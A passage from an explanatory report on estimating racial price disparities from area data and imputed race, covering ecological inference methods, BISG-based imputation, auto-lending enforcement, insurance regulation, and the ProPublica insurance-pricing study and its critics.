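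Critics have objected to the word "solution" in the title of King's book, *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*. Lewis argued in 2001 that the method solves the problem only in the limited sense that, if its assumptions hold, it uses the data better than ordinary regression does. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that King's basic model needs the same assumption as Goodman's regression, because it draws each area's pair of averages without regard to the area's racial make-up. It also needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If white customers pay more in heavily minority ZIP codes, the bounds may limit the resulting bias, but they don't remove it.

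The bounds often do make King's estimates more accurate in practice, and his book discusses adding other facts about each area. But a pricing auditor would need to adapt his method, because King designed it for yes-or-no outcomes such as voting for a party. Without changes, it could estimate the percentage of each group paying more than $1,500, but not the average premium.

Researchers can check such methods against voter records. North Carolina's public voter file lists each person's race, party registration and precinct. Kuriwaki and McCartan totaled the records of 5.1 million voters by precinct and applied several methods to the totals. In the individual records, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters had registered as Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method put the gap at 72 points, and the other methods also overstated it.

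Much of the error arose because Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more likely to be Democrats than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the line's value at 100% Black. The methods were also inaccurate for small groups. No precinct was more than 27% Hispanic, so every method had to extrapolate to an all-Hispanic precinct. Goodman's regression underestimated the percentage of Hispanic voters who were Democrats, and King's method overestimated it.

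When a gap is very large, this test gives an auditor some reason to trust the estimate of its direction, but less reason to trust the estimate of its size. An 18-point error on a 54-point gap is serious, and price gaps of a few percent leave much less room for error. In the same paper's second test, the methods mostly erred in the opposite direction, underestimating how many people voted for different parties for president and Congress.

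### Weaker assumptions and extra information

Recent work has tried to get useful answers from weaker assumptions. Elzayn and colleagues assume only the direction of two differences, one between groups in the same area and the other within a group between areas with high and low minority shares. If both point the same way, the true group gap must lie between the neighborhood estimate and Goodman's, or between the neighborhood estimate and the outer Duncan and Davis bound if that is tighter.

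In the example with averages of $108 and $132, this would put the gap between $14.40 and $40. The first two pricing rules in the table fit, but the third does not, because prices rise with the minority share while minority customers pay less than their white neighbors. An auditor would therefore need a reason to rule out that kind of pricing.

Elzayn and colleagues applied their method to Covid-19 vaccination, using county figures for party and vaccination rates. To check the directions, they also linked health records for about a million people to voter registrations. The resulting bounds on the vaccination rate were 61% to 81% for Democrats and 33% to 56% for Republicans. The bounds on the difference between the parties were about 67% narrower than those of Duncan and Davis. A pricing auditor could do something similar with a survey of customers' premiums and race, even one too small or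 unrepresentative to measure the gap by itself.

Another approach keeps a single estimate but adjusts for other facts about each area. Suppose minority and white customers both pay more in dense cities, and minority customers are more likely to live there. Among equally dense ZIP codes, each group's average price might then be unrelated to the minority share. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that the regression should let each group's price depend separately on such facts. Adding density as one extra term is not enough, because density may raise the two groups' prices by different amounts.

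They tested a flexible version of this approach, which *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) sets out in detail. In North Carolina they used education, income, age, density and distance to a large city or university. This cut the error in the estimated gap between Black and white voters by 6 points compared with King's method, but the estimate was still too high. Adding more facts about an area can also make the estimate unstable, because a fact that nearly determines the area's minority share leaves little variation for the regression to use.

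No one can test from area data alone whether the chosen facts are sufficient. The 2025 paper therefore recommends a routine sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly an unmeasured fact would have to be related to both race and the outcome to overturn the result. For comparison, the researcher can leave out facts that are in the data and see how far the estimate moves. In North Carolina, leaving out any one of them added less than 10 points of bias, so Kuriwaki and McCartan remained confident that Black and white voters differ in party. In a pricing audit, however, a missing fact of similar strength could be enough to erase a 3% price gap.

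### What records of individual purchases show

Grocery purchases give an idea of how much ZIP code averages can miss. *Racial Difference in Retail Prices Paid* (Butters, Sacks and Seo, 2022) used data from 175,428 US households that scanned their purchases between 2006 and 2018. The data include each household's race and the prices it paid, so the researchers didn't need to infer either from an area. The study covered 27,429 products that all the main racial and income groups commonly buy.

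Butters and colleagues compared what each household paid with the average price of the same products. Black households paid 2.4% more than white households, and Hispanic households paid 0.8% more. Controlling for income, education and family make-up reduced the gap between Black and white households to 2.1%. Adding ZIP code fixed effects, which restrict the comparison to households in the same ZIP code, reduced it to 1.2%, half the original figure. The ZIP codes therefore account for a drop of 0.9 percentage points, or about 40%.

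More than half of the adjusted gap is therefore between households in the same ZIP code. An auditor who assigned every household the typical price in its ZIP code would miss that part.

In the same data, area averages can also be misleading about which group paid more. With the controls but without ZIP codes, Asian households paid 0.9% less than white households, and within ZIP codes they paid 2.3% less. The gap was larger within ZIP codes because Asian households tended to live in more expensive ones. An auditor with only ZIP code prices would therefore conclude that Asian households paid more.

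The gaps between neighbors don't mean that shops charged customers by race. Shops post their prices, and Butters and colleagues consider explicit discrimination unlikely for a given product in a given store. Black households bought smaller packages and benefited less from coupons. The researchers estimate that doubling a package's size lowers the price per unit by about a fifth. When they accounted for package size, coupons and ZIP code together, the gaps for Black and Hispanic households fell to about 0.1%. Car ownership seemed to matter too, perhaps because people without cars find it harder to carry large packages home, but the evidence is only a correlation.

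These figures come from an April 2022 draft that its authors marked as preliminary, and it contains some inconsistencies. For instance, it reports yearly gaps between Black and white households of 2.5% to 3.5%, which doesn't fit an overall gap of 2.4%. The broad finding that much of the gap lies within ZIP codes doesn't depend on differences this small.

Where buyers negotiate, neighbors may pay different prices for the same thing. *Estimating Racial Price Differentials in the Housing Market* used more than two million repeat home sales in four metropolitan areas and controlled for the quality of the home and neighborhood. Black and Hispanic buyers paid about 3% more on average, and the premium did not vary significantly with the neighborhood's racial make-up. If one buyer in ten in a neighborhood is Black, a 3% premium raises the average sale price there by only 0.3%, which an auditor comparing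 neighborhoods could hardly distinguish from the effect of slightly better houses.

Ayres and Siegelman sent pairs of testers to car dealerships to bargain for new cars using identical scripts. In more than 300 paired tests, dealers quoted white men significantly lower prices than Black or female testers. Because the quotes depended on the tester's race and gender, researchers could not have found the difference from the dealership's or buyer's address.

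### Online prices that differ between shoppers

Online stores can set prices by place, by person or both. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes research from 2012 on a US online store that charged people in the countryside more than people in large cities. Rural customers had fewer competing shops nearby and were poorer on average. If a store sets prices only by location, test purchases from different ZIP codes can show how its prices affect different groups.

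The results can still depend on how the auditor compares the prices. *Data Dictionary for File "PRICE_ZIP_DATA.CSV"* (Becerril Arreola, 2023) reports an analysis of more than half a million prices from an unnamed online retailer. It estimates that prices in a ZIP code with only Black households are 50 cents lower, 10 cents higher or 1 cent lower than in one with no Black households, depending on how the analysis matches prices before comparing them. The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. For Asian households, the estimate is positive in all four versions of the analysis, but it is only about 5 cents with the closest matching. Those 5 cents are the estimated difference between a ZIP code with no Asian households and one with only Asian households, so if everyone in a ZIP code sees the same price, the gap between Asian and other shoppers would be smaller.

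Personalized pricing means adapting prices to information about an individual shopper, such as past purchases. Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2020 that most stores did not seem to do this yet. He suggested that stores may fear a backlash, lack the data or skill, or personalize prices without anyone noticing. For example, a store could show everyone the same price on its website but email different discount coupons to different customers. An auditor who collected the website's prices in every ZIP code would not detect the differences in what customers paid.

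Shoppers can see different prices even when a company denies using personal data. In late 2025 the grocery-delivery company Instacart acknowledged that its retail partners were testing different prices on its service, Good Morning America reported. A study of the tests estimated that the differences could cost a family of four $1,200 a year. Instacart described the tests as limited, short-term and randomized, and said prices did not depend on personal data such as income or shopping history.

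If the company did assign prices at random, shoppers in the same ZIP code could pay different amounts, but no racial group should pay more on average over many purchases. If it used shopping history, one racial group could pay more on average than another within the same ZIP code. An auditor who collected one price per ZIP code couldn't tell these cases apart, and might mistake random differences between shoppers for differences between places. Collecting many prices at the same time in the same ZIP code would reveal the variation between shoppers, but the auditor would also need to know the shoppers' race to find out whether prices differ by race.

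## Imputing race from names and addresses

Companies and regulators have lists of customers' names, addresses and the prices they paid, which outside auditors usually lack. They can use the names and addresses to impute race, which means estimating how likely each customer is to belong to each racial group. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came out of health care research. US regulators later used it to bring cases against car lenders.

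### One person's probability

BISG combines two census tables. One gives the racial make-up of people with each surname, and the other gives the number of people of each race in each small area. For a person with surname *s* in place *g*, Bayes' rule makes the probability of belonging to race *r* proportional to

*P(r | s) × P(g | r, s)*

The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to the race. The second is the share of people with that race and surname who live in that place. The two tables don't supply the second factor, so BISG replaces it with *P(g | r)*, the share of everyone of that race who lives there. Dividing by the total for all races makes the probabilities add up to 1:

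*P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]*

Baines and Courchane (2014), in *Fair Lending: Implications for the Indirect Auto Finance Market*, work through the case of someone named Johnson who lives in a census tract in Washington, DC:

| | Share of people named Johnson | Adults in the tract per 100,000 of the group nationwide | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
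| Black | 33.8% | 3.69 | 124.7 | 51% |
| White | 61.6% | 1.71 | 105.3 | 43% |
| All other groups | 4.6% | 0.94 to 3.71 | 13.6 | 6% |

This Johnson is more likely to be Black than white, even though most Johnsons are white and the tract has far more white adults (49%) than Black adults (18%). The estimate depends on how the name and the tract each compare with the country as a whole. Nationwide there are about 0.17 Black adults for every white adult. That ratio is about three times as high among Johnsons and about twice as high in the tract. Multiplying 0.17 by both factors gives odds of roughly 1.2 to 1 that this Johnson is Black rather than white.

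Baines and Courchane call this extra movement "lift". Among car buyers whose surname and tract were both 40% to 50% Black, the average BISG probability of being Black was 83.5%. That figure is right if the name and the address are separate pieces of evidence, but if they overlap, BISG counts some of the evidence twice.

A newer version, BIFSG, also uses the first name. It multiplies each product by *P(f | r)*, the share of people of race *r* who have first name *f*. If Johnson's first name were three times as common among Black people as in every other group, the probability of being Black would rise from 51% to about 76%.

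### When names and places are related

BISG depends on conditional independence, the assumption that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. BIFSG also requires first names to be unrelated to surname and place within each race. Names and places may still be related in the whole population, because both are related to race.

The assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other, or when a racial category lumps together groups with different names and settlement patterns. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the example of an Asian American named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, reduce the problem by using voter lists,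 which show how surnames are distributed across places.

Surnames are also an especially weak clue for Black Americans. The census list that Baines and Courchane used has 151,671 surnames, and only 0.08% of them, about 120 names, belong to Black people more than 90% of the time. For white people the figure is 67.8%. When a surname isn't distinctive, BISG relies on the address to decide whether someone is Black or white, which matters a great deal when the address also affects the price.

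The census tables can be wrong for a company's customers even if conditional independence holds. In 2012, Black households were 13.0% of US households but made 6.0% of financed new-car purchases, according to survey figures in Baines and Courchane. (For used cars the share was 14.4%.) If those national ratios held in the Washington tract, the probability that a new-car buyer named Johnson was Black would be roughly 30% instead of 51%. McCartan and colleagues recommend using the racial make-up of the population under study instead of the national one where an auditor knows or can estimate it.

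### The dispute over car loans

People who finance a car through a dealership usually borrow from a separate lender. The lender sets an interest rate based on risk and lets the dealer charge a higher one. The difference is called the dealer markup, and the lender and dealer may share the extra interest. Because the dealer chooses the markup, two borrowers with the same credit can pay different rates.

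In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally, one of the largest of these lenders, to pay an $18 million penalty and $80 million in damages, or about $340 per affected borrower. The agencies had determined that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers paid higher markups than similar white borrowers between April 2011 and December 2013. Lenders can't normally record race on car loans, and Chen and colleagues report that the government relied on BISG. Cases against Honda's and Toyota's finance companies and Fifth Third Bank followed in 2015 and 2016.

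Eleven months after the Ally order, Baines and Courchane published a study commissioned by the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' trade group. They analyzed 8.2 million car-loan contracts and tested BISG on about 292,000 mortgage applications, for which race was on record. They concluded that BISG overstated the number of minority borrowers and probably the gaps in markup. After adjusting for errors in the proxy and for business factors such as location and credit tier, they found the differences "largely explained".

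Baines and Courchane also want borrowers compared within dealerships, for a reason unrelated to names. Suppose one dealer adds one percentage point to every loan and another adds two, and minority borrowers use the second dealer more often. The lender's records would show a racial gap even though neither dealer treats its own customers differently by race. Comparing borrowers within dealerships is the right way to find out whether a dealer discriminates, but it leaves out the gap between dealers, which is part of what the lender's minority customers pay.

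They also wanted to count borrowers as harmed only if their BISG probability was at least 50%. Under that cutoff, Johnson would qualify for a refund with a probability of 51%, but a neighbor with 49% would not.

The House Financial Services Committee's Republican staff attacked the cases in *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), a report that the committee did not formally adopt. Citing internal CFPB documents, they wrote that the proxy identified only about 19 of every 100 Black applicants in a dataset where race was known. They also accused the bureau of refusing to control for other causes of the gaps.

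The number of people a proxy identifies depends heavily on the cutoff, so the figure of 19 is less damning than it sounds. When Chen and colleagues raised their cutoff from 50% to 90% in mortgage data, using location alone, the share of applicants left without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%. A method that uses the probabilities directly doesn't label anyone, so it needs no cutoff. A proxy that misses most Black borrowers could make the measured gap too small or too large, depending on which borrowers it misses. The staff's complaint about missing controls more directly challenges the claim that the gaps came from discrimination.

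In 2018 Congress voided the CFPB's bulletin on indirect auto lenders but left the Equal Credit Opportunity Act unchanged. In a later study of CFPB data, described by the Chicago Fed, the economist Lanning again used proxies based on surname and location. He found that Black borrowers paid higher interest rates and that racial animus among dealers was the likely cause. AFSA's *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) responded by citing the earlier criticisms of BISG.

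### Labels and weights

An auditor can estimate a price gap from these probabilities by thresholding or weighting. Thresholding assigns customers to a group if their probability of belonging to it is above a cutoff, then averages the prices in each group. Weighting counts each customer's price toward every group's average in proportion to those probabilities, so Johnson's price would have a weight of 51% in the Black average and 43% in the white average. Both methods resemble the earlier ones for whole ZIP codes, except that each customer has a separate probability.

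Even perfectly accurate race probabilities can give the wrong gap in approval rates. Chen and colleagues give the example of a lender that favors minority applicants over their white neighbors. In a rich neighborhood that is 70% white, it approves 70% of white and 80% of minority applicants. In an equally large poor neighborhood that is 30% white, it approves 20% of white and 30% of minority applicants. Overall, it approves 55% of white and 45% of minority applicants, a gap of 10 points. Labeling everyone by their neighborhood's majority gives a gap of 46 points, and weighting applicants by their neighborhood's racial shares gives 18.4.

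Thresholding labels minority applicants in the rich neighborhood as white, and their high approval rate raises the white average. It also labels white applicants in the poor neighborhood as minority, which lowers the minority average. These errors could have the opposite effect under other lending patterns, so the bias in Chen and colleagues' formula for thresholding has no fixed direction.

Weighting has a single source of error. It assigns the same average outcome to everyone with the same name and address, so it misses any racial difference among them. If *d* is the average amount that minority customers pay above white customers with the same name and address, and *d* is the same everywhere, then

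*true gap = weighted gap + (1 − γ) × d*

Here γ is the variance of the imputed probabilities divided by the variance of actual minority status. It plays the same role as γ in the comparison of ZIP codes, where it measured segregation. Adding names moves the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, which brings γ closer to 1 and shrinks the missing part. But if minority customers pay more than otherwise similar white customers, weighting still understates the gap. Weighting understated the gap in the same mortgage records where Chen and colleagues had found that cutoff labels overstated it.

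Weighting is therefore correct when race makes no difference to the price among people with the same proxy values. This is true of a pricing algorithm if the proxy includes every input the algorithm uses. A name and an address would rarely be enough. If an insurer also uses credit scores, and scores differ by race among people with the same name and address, the race model must include the score too. The auditor then needs to know how credit scores vary by race, which the census doesn't record.

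### Using surnames to separate race from place

McCartan and colleagues assume instead that surname makes no difference to an outcome, such as a price, among people of the same race in the same place with the same other recorded characteristics. Their assumption lets race affect the outcome directly, which weighting doesn't allow. Their method, BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), uses surname as an instrument, meaning a variable that is related to race and is related to the outcome only through race.

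Suppose that in one ZIP code, customers with one surname are 90% minority and pay $118 on average, while customers with another surname are 20% minority and pay $104. Let *m* and *w* be the average prices for minority and white customers there:

0.9 × *m* + 0.1 × *w* = 118

0.2 × *m* + 0.8 × *w* = 104

The solution is *m* = $120 and *w* = $100, a gap of $20. If the two surnames are equally common, weighting gives a gap of only $9.90. The calculation works like Goodman's regression, with surnames in place of ZIP codes. Since it compares people within one ZIP code, a location factor that raises everyone's price there doesn't distort the gap.

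With thousands of surnames, there are far more equations than unknowns. Solving the equations by ordinary regression can produce impossible answers, such as a negative probability, so BIRDiE uses a statistical model that rules these out and can share information between places. McCartan and colleagues designed the model for outcomes that fall into categories, but they say it can be extended. An auditor would have to extend it or sort premiums into bands.

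They tested the methods on a million North Carolina voters whose race and party registration are both on record. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with weighting, 32.5 with thresholding and 48.5 with BIRDiE. All three used the same BISG probabilities, which predicted the right group for nearly 80% of voters, so high accuracy in predicting race doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the gap. Using blocks instead of counties for the address helped only slightly.

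Party registration is a favorable test for BIRDiE because officials don't assign people to parties based on their surnames. A car dealer, however, sees the buyer's name. If the dealer quotes a white buyer a higher price because the surname sounds Hispanic, the surname affects the price directly and BIRDiE's assumption fails. It also fails if prices differ among Asian buyers of different nationalities, because their surnames differ too. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames by likely national origin and checking whether the estimate changes.

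*ℓBISG* (2026) says BIRDiE's assumption is often more credible than the one behind weighting. That seems right for actual bills, because customers of different races in one ZIP code can differ in many ways that affect the price. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) discusses what to do when an address affects credit approval in ways that race doesn't explain. One option is to model places separately, as BIRDiE can. Another is to impute race from surnames alone, which avoids the problem but makes the estimate less precise.

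### Bounds without an assumption

An auditor who doesn't trust either assumption can still calculate which gaps are possible. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider two lists that nobody can join. The company's list has names, addresses and outcomes, and the census data have names, addresses and race. Even very large lists don't show how race and outcomes are related among people with the same name and address.

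Suppose 60% of the customers with a certain surname and ZIP code are minorities, the rest are white, and 30% of all these customers pay more than $1,500. If everyone paying that much is a minority, 50% of minority customers and no white customers do. If everyone paying that much is white, 75% of white customers and no minority customers do. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 50 points higher for minority customers to 75 points higher for white customers. The Duncan and Davis bounds for ZIP codes use the same reasoning. Kallus and colleagues apply it to each combination of proxy values and then combine the results. Statisticians call the resulting range a partial identification set.

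A better proxy narrows the range of possible racial gaps, as does a less racially mixed ZIP code. Kallus and colleagues found that location and income left a wide range for gaps in mortgage lending, while genetic data predicted race well enough to give a narrow range for gaps in drug dosing. Even a wide range can show that a gap exists if it excludes zero.

The range also shrinks to one value if the proxy fully determines the outcome, as a ZIP code does for test quotes. The difficulties above arise with actual bills, or when an auditor labels people by race anyway.

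### Test quotes with imputed race in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues labeled people by race to measure the errors this causes. They took North Carolina's voter file, which also contains names and addresses, and kept 1,851,858 voters with driver's licenses in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters. For premiums, they used average monthly quotes from CarInsurance.com for a driver with good credit, a clean record, a 2017 Honda Accord and the minimum coverage the state allows. They assigned each voter the quote for their ZIP code, age group and sex. Voters who match on all three therefore have the same premium in the data, even though their own premiums may differ.

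Xin and colleagues then calculated BIFSG probabilities and labeled each voter with the most probable group. According to self-reported race, Black voters' assigned premiums were $2.655 a month higher than white voters' on average. The next table shows who received the Black and white labels:

| Self-reported race | Average premium above white voters' | Voters labeled Black | Voters labeled white |
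|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.655 | 280,480 | 140,072 |
| White | $0 | 82,036 | 1,126,267 |
| Hispanic | $3.546 | 3,983 | 12,409 |
| Asian | $2.041 | 1,836 | 6,533 |
| Other | $2.533 | 11,346 | 22,671 |

The paper's 73.9% "accuracy" for Black voters is the share of people labeled Black who reported being Black. Of the 433,825 voters who reported being Black, only about 65% were labeled Black, and most of the rest were labeled white.

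Now suppose that mislabeled voters pay the average for their own race. The people labeled Black would then average

(280,480 × 2.655 + 3,983 × 3.546 + 1,836 × 2.041 + 11,346 × 2.533) / 379,681 = $2.084

above the white average. The 82,036 white voters add nothing to the top of the fraction but are part of the total below. The same sum for people labeled white gives $0.372, since more than a tenth of them are Black. The measured gap would be $2.084 − $0.372 = $1.712, about a third less than the true one. Xin and colleagues call this mixing, and it is the same dilution that mixed ZIP codes cause.

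They also prove that mixing must reduce the overall variation between groups if the errors balance, meaning that as many Black people are labeled white as white people are labeled Black. They describe the errors in North Carolina as comparatively balanced, though 1.7 times as many Black voters were labeled white as the reverse. But the drop to $1.712 doesn't depend on balance, because it is calculated directly from the counts.

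But when Xin and colleagues compared the assigned premiums of people with different labels, the gap came out larger than the true one:

| Gap from white voters, dollars a month | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Imputed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.655 | 1.712 | 3.421 |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 2.524 | 3.323 |
| Asian | 2.041 | 1.677 | 1.765 |
| Other | 2.533 | 1.330 | 2.928 |

The gap is larger because the address helps determine both the label and the premium, so mislabeled voters' premiums differ from the average for their race. A Black voter in a mostly white ZIP code is more likely to be labeled white, and will also have a low premium if premiums are low in such ZIP codes. A white voter in a mostly Black ZIP code with high premiums is more likely to be labeled Black. The group labeled Black therefore loses many Black voters with low premiums and gains white voters with high premiums.

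A small example reproduces the pattern. An expensive ZIP code has 800 Black and 200 white residents and a price of $120. A cheap one has 200 Black and 800 white residents and a price of $100. Black residents pay $116 on average and white residents $104, a gap of $12. Suppose the method labels the majority in each ZIP code correctly but mislabels half of the minority as the majority. Of the 1,000 people labeled Black, 900 are Black and 100 are white. If the mislabeled people were a random sample of their race, the measured gap would shrink to $9.60. But 900 of the people labeled Black live in the expensive ZIP code, so the average for that group is $118. The average for people labeled white is $102, so the measured gap is $16.

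Xin and colleagues found direct evidence of this in the labels. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond what its size would predict, the number of voters labeled Black minus the number who reported being Black rose by about 22. The labels therefore make the ZIP codes look more segregated than they are. (The paper's formula subtracts the counts in the opposite order, but its averages match the table of labels only if the self-reported count is subtracted from the labeled count.) The labeling errors that racial make-up didn't explain were also related to premiums, though this part of the analysis used only 100 ZIP codes.

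Statistical controls reduced the gaps, but imputed race still overstated the one between Black and white voters by about 30%. With age and sex held constant, that gap was $2.550 by self-reported race and $3.263 by imputed race. Adding the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced these to $1.736 and $2.272. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the two measures nearly agreed after the controls were added.

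The size of the overstatement is specific to this dataset, in which premiums can't differ between neighbors of the same age group and sex. In an audit of actual bills, mixing would also shrink any measured racial differences within a ZIP code, so the net error could be an overstatement or an understatement.

### Insurance rules in Colorado and New York

Colorado has drafted a test for insurers that closely resembles this design. A 2021 law, SB21-169, forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's insurance regulator released a draft rule for life insurance underwriting that would require insurers to impute applicants' race with BIFSG every year and regress approvals and premiums on the result, controlling for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use. An insurer that found a statistically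 significant gap above set tolerances would have to look for the data responsible.

Insurers objected that the draft was too prescriptive. In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers proposed an alternative that would allow other imputation methods and more choice of controls. It would also have insurers control for the output of their own models. If a model produces higher premiums for Black applicants and the insurer charges exactly those premiums, controlling for the model's output removes the gap from the test's results.

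In March 2026 Xin and colleagues still described Colorado's testing framework as a draft. Their results give reason for caution about its use of imputed race, but they don't show whether a life insurance test would overstate or understate a racial gap. If life insurance premiums depend less on address than car insurance premiums do, the main effect of imputation errors could be to mix the racial groups together, and the test could miss a real gap.

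New York's insurance regulator took a looser approach in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024. The regulator encourages insurers to measure whether their underwriting or pricing falls disproportionately on a protected group, but doesn't expect them to collect race data to do so. They may use data they already have or infer group membership with "accepted statistical methodologies". The letter doesn't prescribe a method, so an insurer could choose labels or weights, and the two can produce quite different gaps.

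## Comparing prices with insurance losses

In insurance, a price gap between areas may simply reflect differences in the cost of claims. In the Illinois quotes that Huang and Hooker analyzed, the average price was $482 a year in minority ZIP codes, 35.5% more than the $356 average elsewhere. Claims cost insurers only 11.6% more in the minority ZIP codes. If prices rose in proportion to claim costs, that would account for about $41 of the $126 gap and leave $85 unexplained.

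ProPublica reports that most states ban rates that are "unfairly discriminatory" in the actuarial sense described earlier, so the cost of claims is central to any accusation of overcharging. An auditor who shows only that minority areas face higher prices hasn't shown that the prices break this rule. In 2015, for instance, the Consumer Federation of America used income and population density in place of risk, and NAMIC objected that these are poor substitutes for claims.

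Auditors can compare prices with claims in two ways. They can compare test quotes with the average loss, which is the amount paid in claims in an area divided by the number of cars insured there. If 5 in every 100 cars have a claim each year and the average claim is $4,000, the average loss is $200 per car. Auditors can also calculate the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums collected. If insurers collect $300 per car in the same area, the loss ratio is 67%, and the other $100 goes to expenses and profit.

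### Test quotes and average losses

ProPublica and Consumer Reports asked insurance regulators in all 50 states and Washington, DC, for claims by ZIP code. Only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them. The records pool the claims of many insurers, so they don't show what any one company paid out in a ZIP code. They cover about 70% of the market in Texas and nearly all of it in California and Missouri.

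The main test customer, the safe 30-year-old driver described earlier, was a teacher with excellent credit who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. Her quotes were for liability insurance, which pays for injuries and damage a driver causes to others.

For each company, ProPublica fitted two curves relating quotes to average loss, one for minority ZIP codes and one for the rest. It used smoothing splines, which can bend to follow the data, because insurers don't publish their pricing formulas. It left out ZIP codes with average losses below $25 or above $400 (below $50 or above $300 in Illinois). It then selected the ZIP codes with average losses above $250 ($200 in Illinois), so that the two groups would have similar losses. For these, it averaged the prices each curve predicted and divided the minority average by the other. A result of 1.10 means quotes were 10% higher in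 minority ZIP codes.

| State | Years of claims | Companies with quotes more than 10% higher in minority ZIP codes | Variation in minority ZIP code quotes that average loss explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 2012–2014 | 33 of 34 | 1% to 14%, depending on the company |
| Missouri | 2011–2015 | 21 of 25 | 0% to 51% |
| Texas | 2011–2015 | 9 of 18 | 4% to 63% |
| California | 2007–2011 | 8 of 21 | 54% to 88% |

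The counts overstate how many separate findings there are, because companies in the same corporate group often charge almost the same prices. California's eight companies belong to three groups. The Texas count also depends heavily on the cutoff. Six of the nine companies' prices were between 10% and 11% higher, so a cutoff of 11% would have left three companies.

The last column matters as much as the counts. In Illinois, where large gaps were most common, average loss explained at most 14% of the variation in any company's quotes across minority ZIP codes. For 20 of the 34 companies, the relationship was not statistically significant at the 5% level. ProPublica interprets the poor fit as a sign that premiums depend only weakly on risk. But the fit would also be poor if companies priced carefully on their own estimates of risk and the pooled losses were a bad measure of those estimates.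 Either way, when a company's quotes barely change with average loss, comparing ZIP codes with similar losses gives nearly the same result as comparing prices alone.

Across the four states, the share of companies with large gaps is smaller where average loss explains quotes better. California regulates car insurance most strictly of the four, so its insurers may keep their prices closer to risk. Its loss figures may also suit this comparison better, because they adjust for ZIP codes with few drivers and cap claims at the minimum coverage, which the other three states' figures don't. If the data are the reason for the pattern, better figures from Illinois and Missouri would shrink some of the gaps there, but four states are too few to tell whether the data are the reason.

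In Illinois, the price gaps were about the same size at every level of loss. In the other three states, they appeared only where losses were high, because quotes rose with losses in minority ZIP codes but stayed about level in other ZIP codes.

Small ZIP codes could produce that second pattern by chance. Suppose a rural ZIP code has 200 insured cars. Over five years, a single $50,000 injury claim adds $50 a year to its average loss per car. An insurer that treats the claim as bad luck won't raise its price to match. If most such ZIP codes are white, keeping only those with recorded losses above $250 puts many ZIP codes in the white group whose losses were high by chance, and their prices look low for their risk.

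California insurers could also choose which neighboring ZIP codes to group with thinly populated ones. Some groupings gave risky rural ZIP codes lower prices than the state's loss figures warranted. Part of California's gap may therefore reflect rural white drivers paying too little rather than minority drivers paying too much.

California's regulator first called the study's method flawed, then based a new check of insurers' rate filings on it. The regulator required two insurers to adjust their rates after finding mistakes in how they grouped ZIP codes, according to Consumer Watchdog's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates*, a reprint of ProPublica's follow-up story. It still said the study had revealed no "valid legal issues".

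### Dangerous roads or risky drivers

The industry's main objection came from the chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group. Lynch (2017), in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, argued that the study compared one person's premium with everybody's losses.

In his example, people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost insurers $200 and people who drive 5,000 miles cost $100. Everyone in one ZIP code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a mostly minority ZIP code drives 5,000. A test customer who drives 10,000 miles should pay $200 in either place. But the average loss is $200 in the first ZIP code and $100 in the minority one, so her quote equals the average loss in the first and is twice the average loss in the second. The insurer appears to charge the minority area double, although the price is fair.

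ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied that they had compared quotes in minority ZIP codes with quotes in whiter ones that had similar accident costs. Their response, in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017), describes the study more accurately than Lynch does, because the study would never have matched his two ZIP codes. But a third ZIP code, with safer roads, brings the problem back:

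| | Miles each resident drives | Claims per 5,000 miles | Average loss | Fair quote for 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White ZIP code A | 10,000 | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Minority ZIP code B | 5,000 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| White ZIP code C | 10,000 | $50 | $100 | $100 |

ZIP codes B and C have the same average loss, so the study would compare them and find that the quote in B, the minority ZIP code, is double the quote in C. Average loss is low in B because people drive little and low in C because the roads are safe. Both quotes are fair because only the safe roads make the test customer cheaper to insure.

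More generally, treat the average loss in a ZIP code as *r × k*, where *r* is the danger of the place and *k* is how costly its residents are to insure compared with other drivers. The fair quote for a test customer whose own cost factor is *t* is *r × t*, ignoring expenses. If two ZIP codes have the same average loss, then

*fair quote in B / fair quote in C = k in C / k in B*

Repeating the test on other customers doesn't answer the objection, because the test customer's own factor *t* has dropped out. ProPublica got similar results for 44 profiles that differed in age, gender, number of drivers and number of cars, which shows that the gap isn't peculiar to a 30-year-old teacher. But as long as insurers multiply a location factor by a driver factor, every profile would show the same false gap between B and C. The 44 profiles could help if the auditor weighted them to match the drivers in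 each ZIP code. ProPublica checked them only against the national population.

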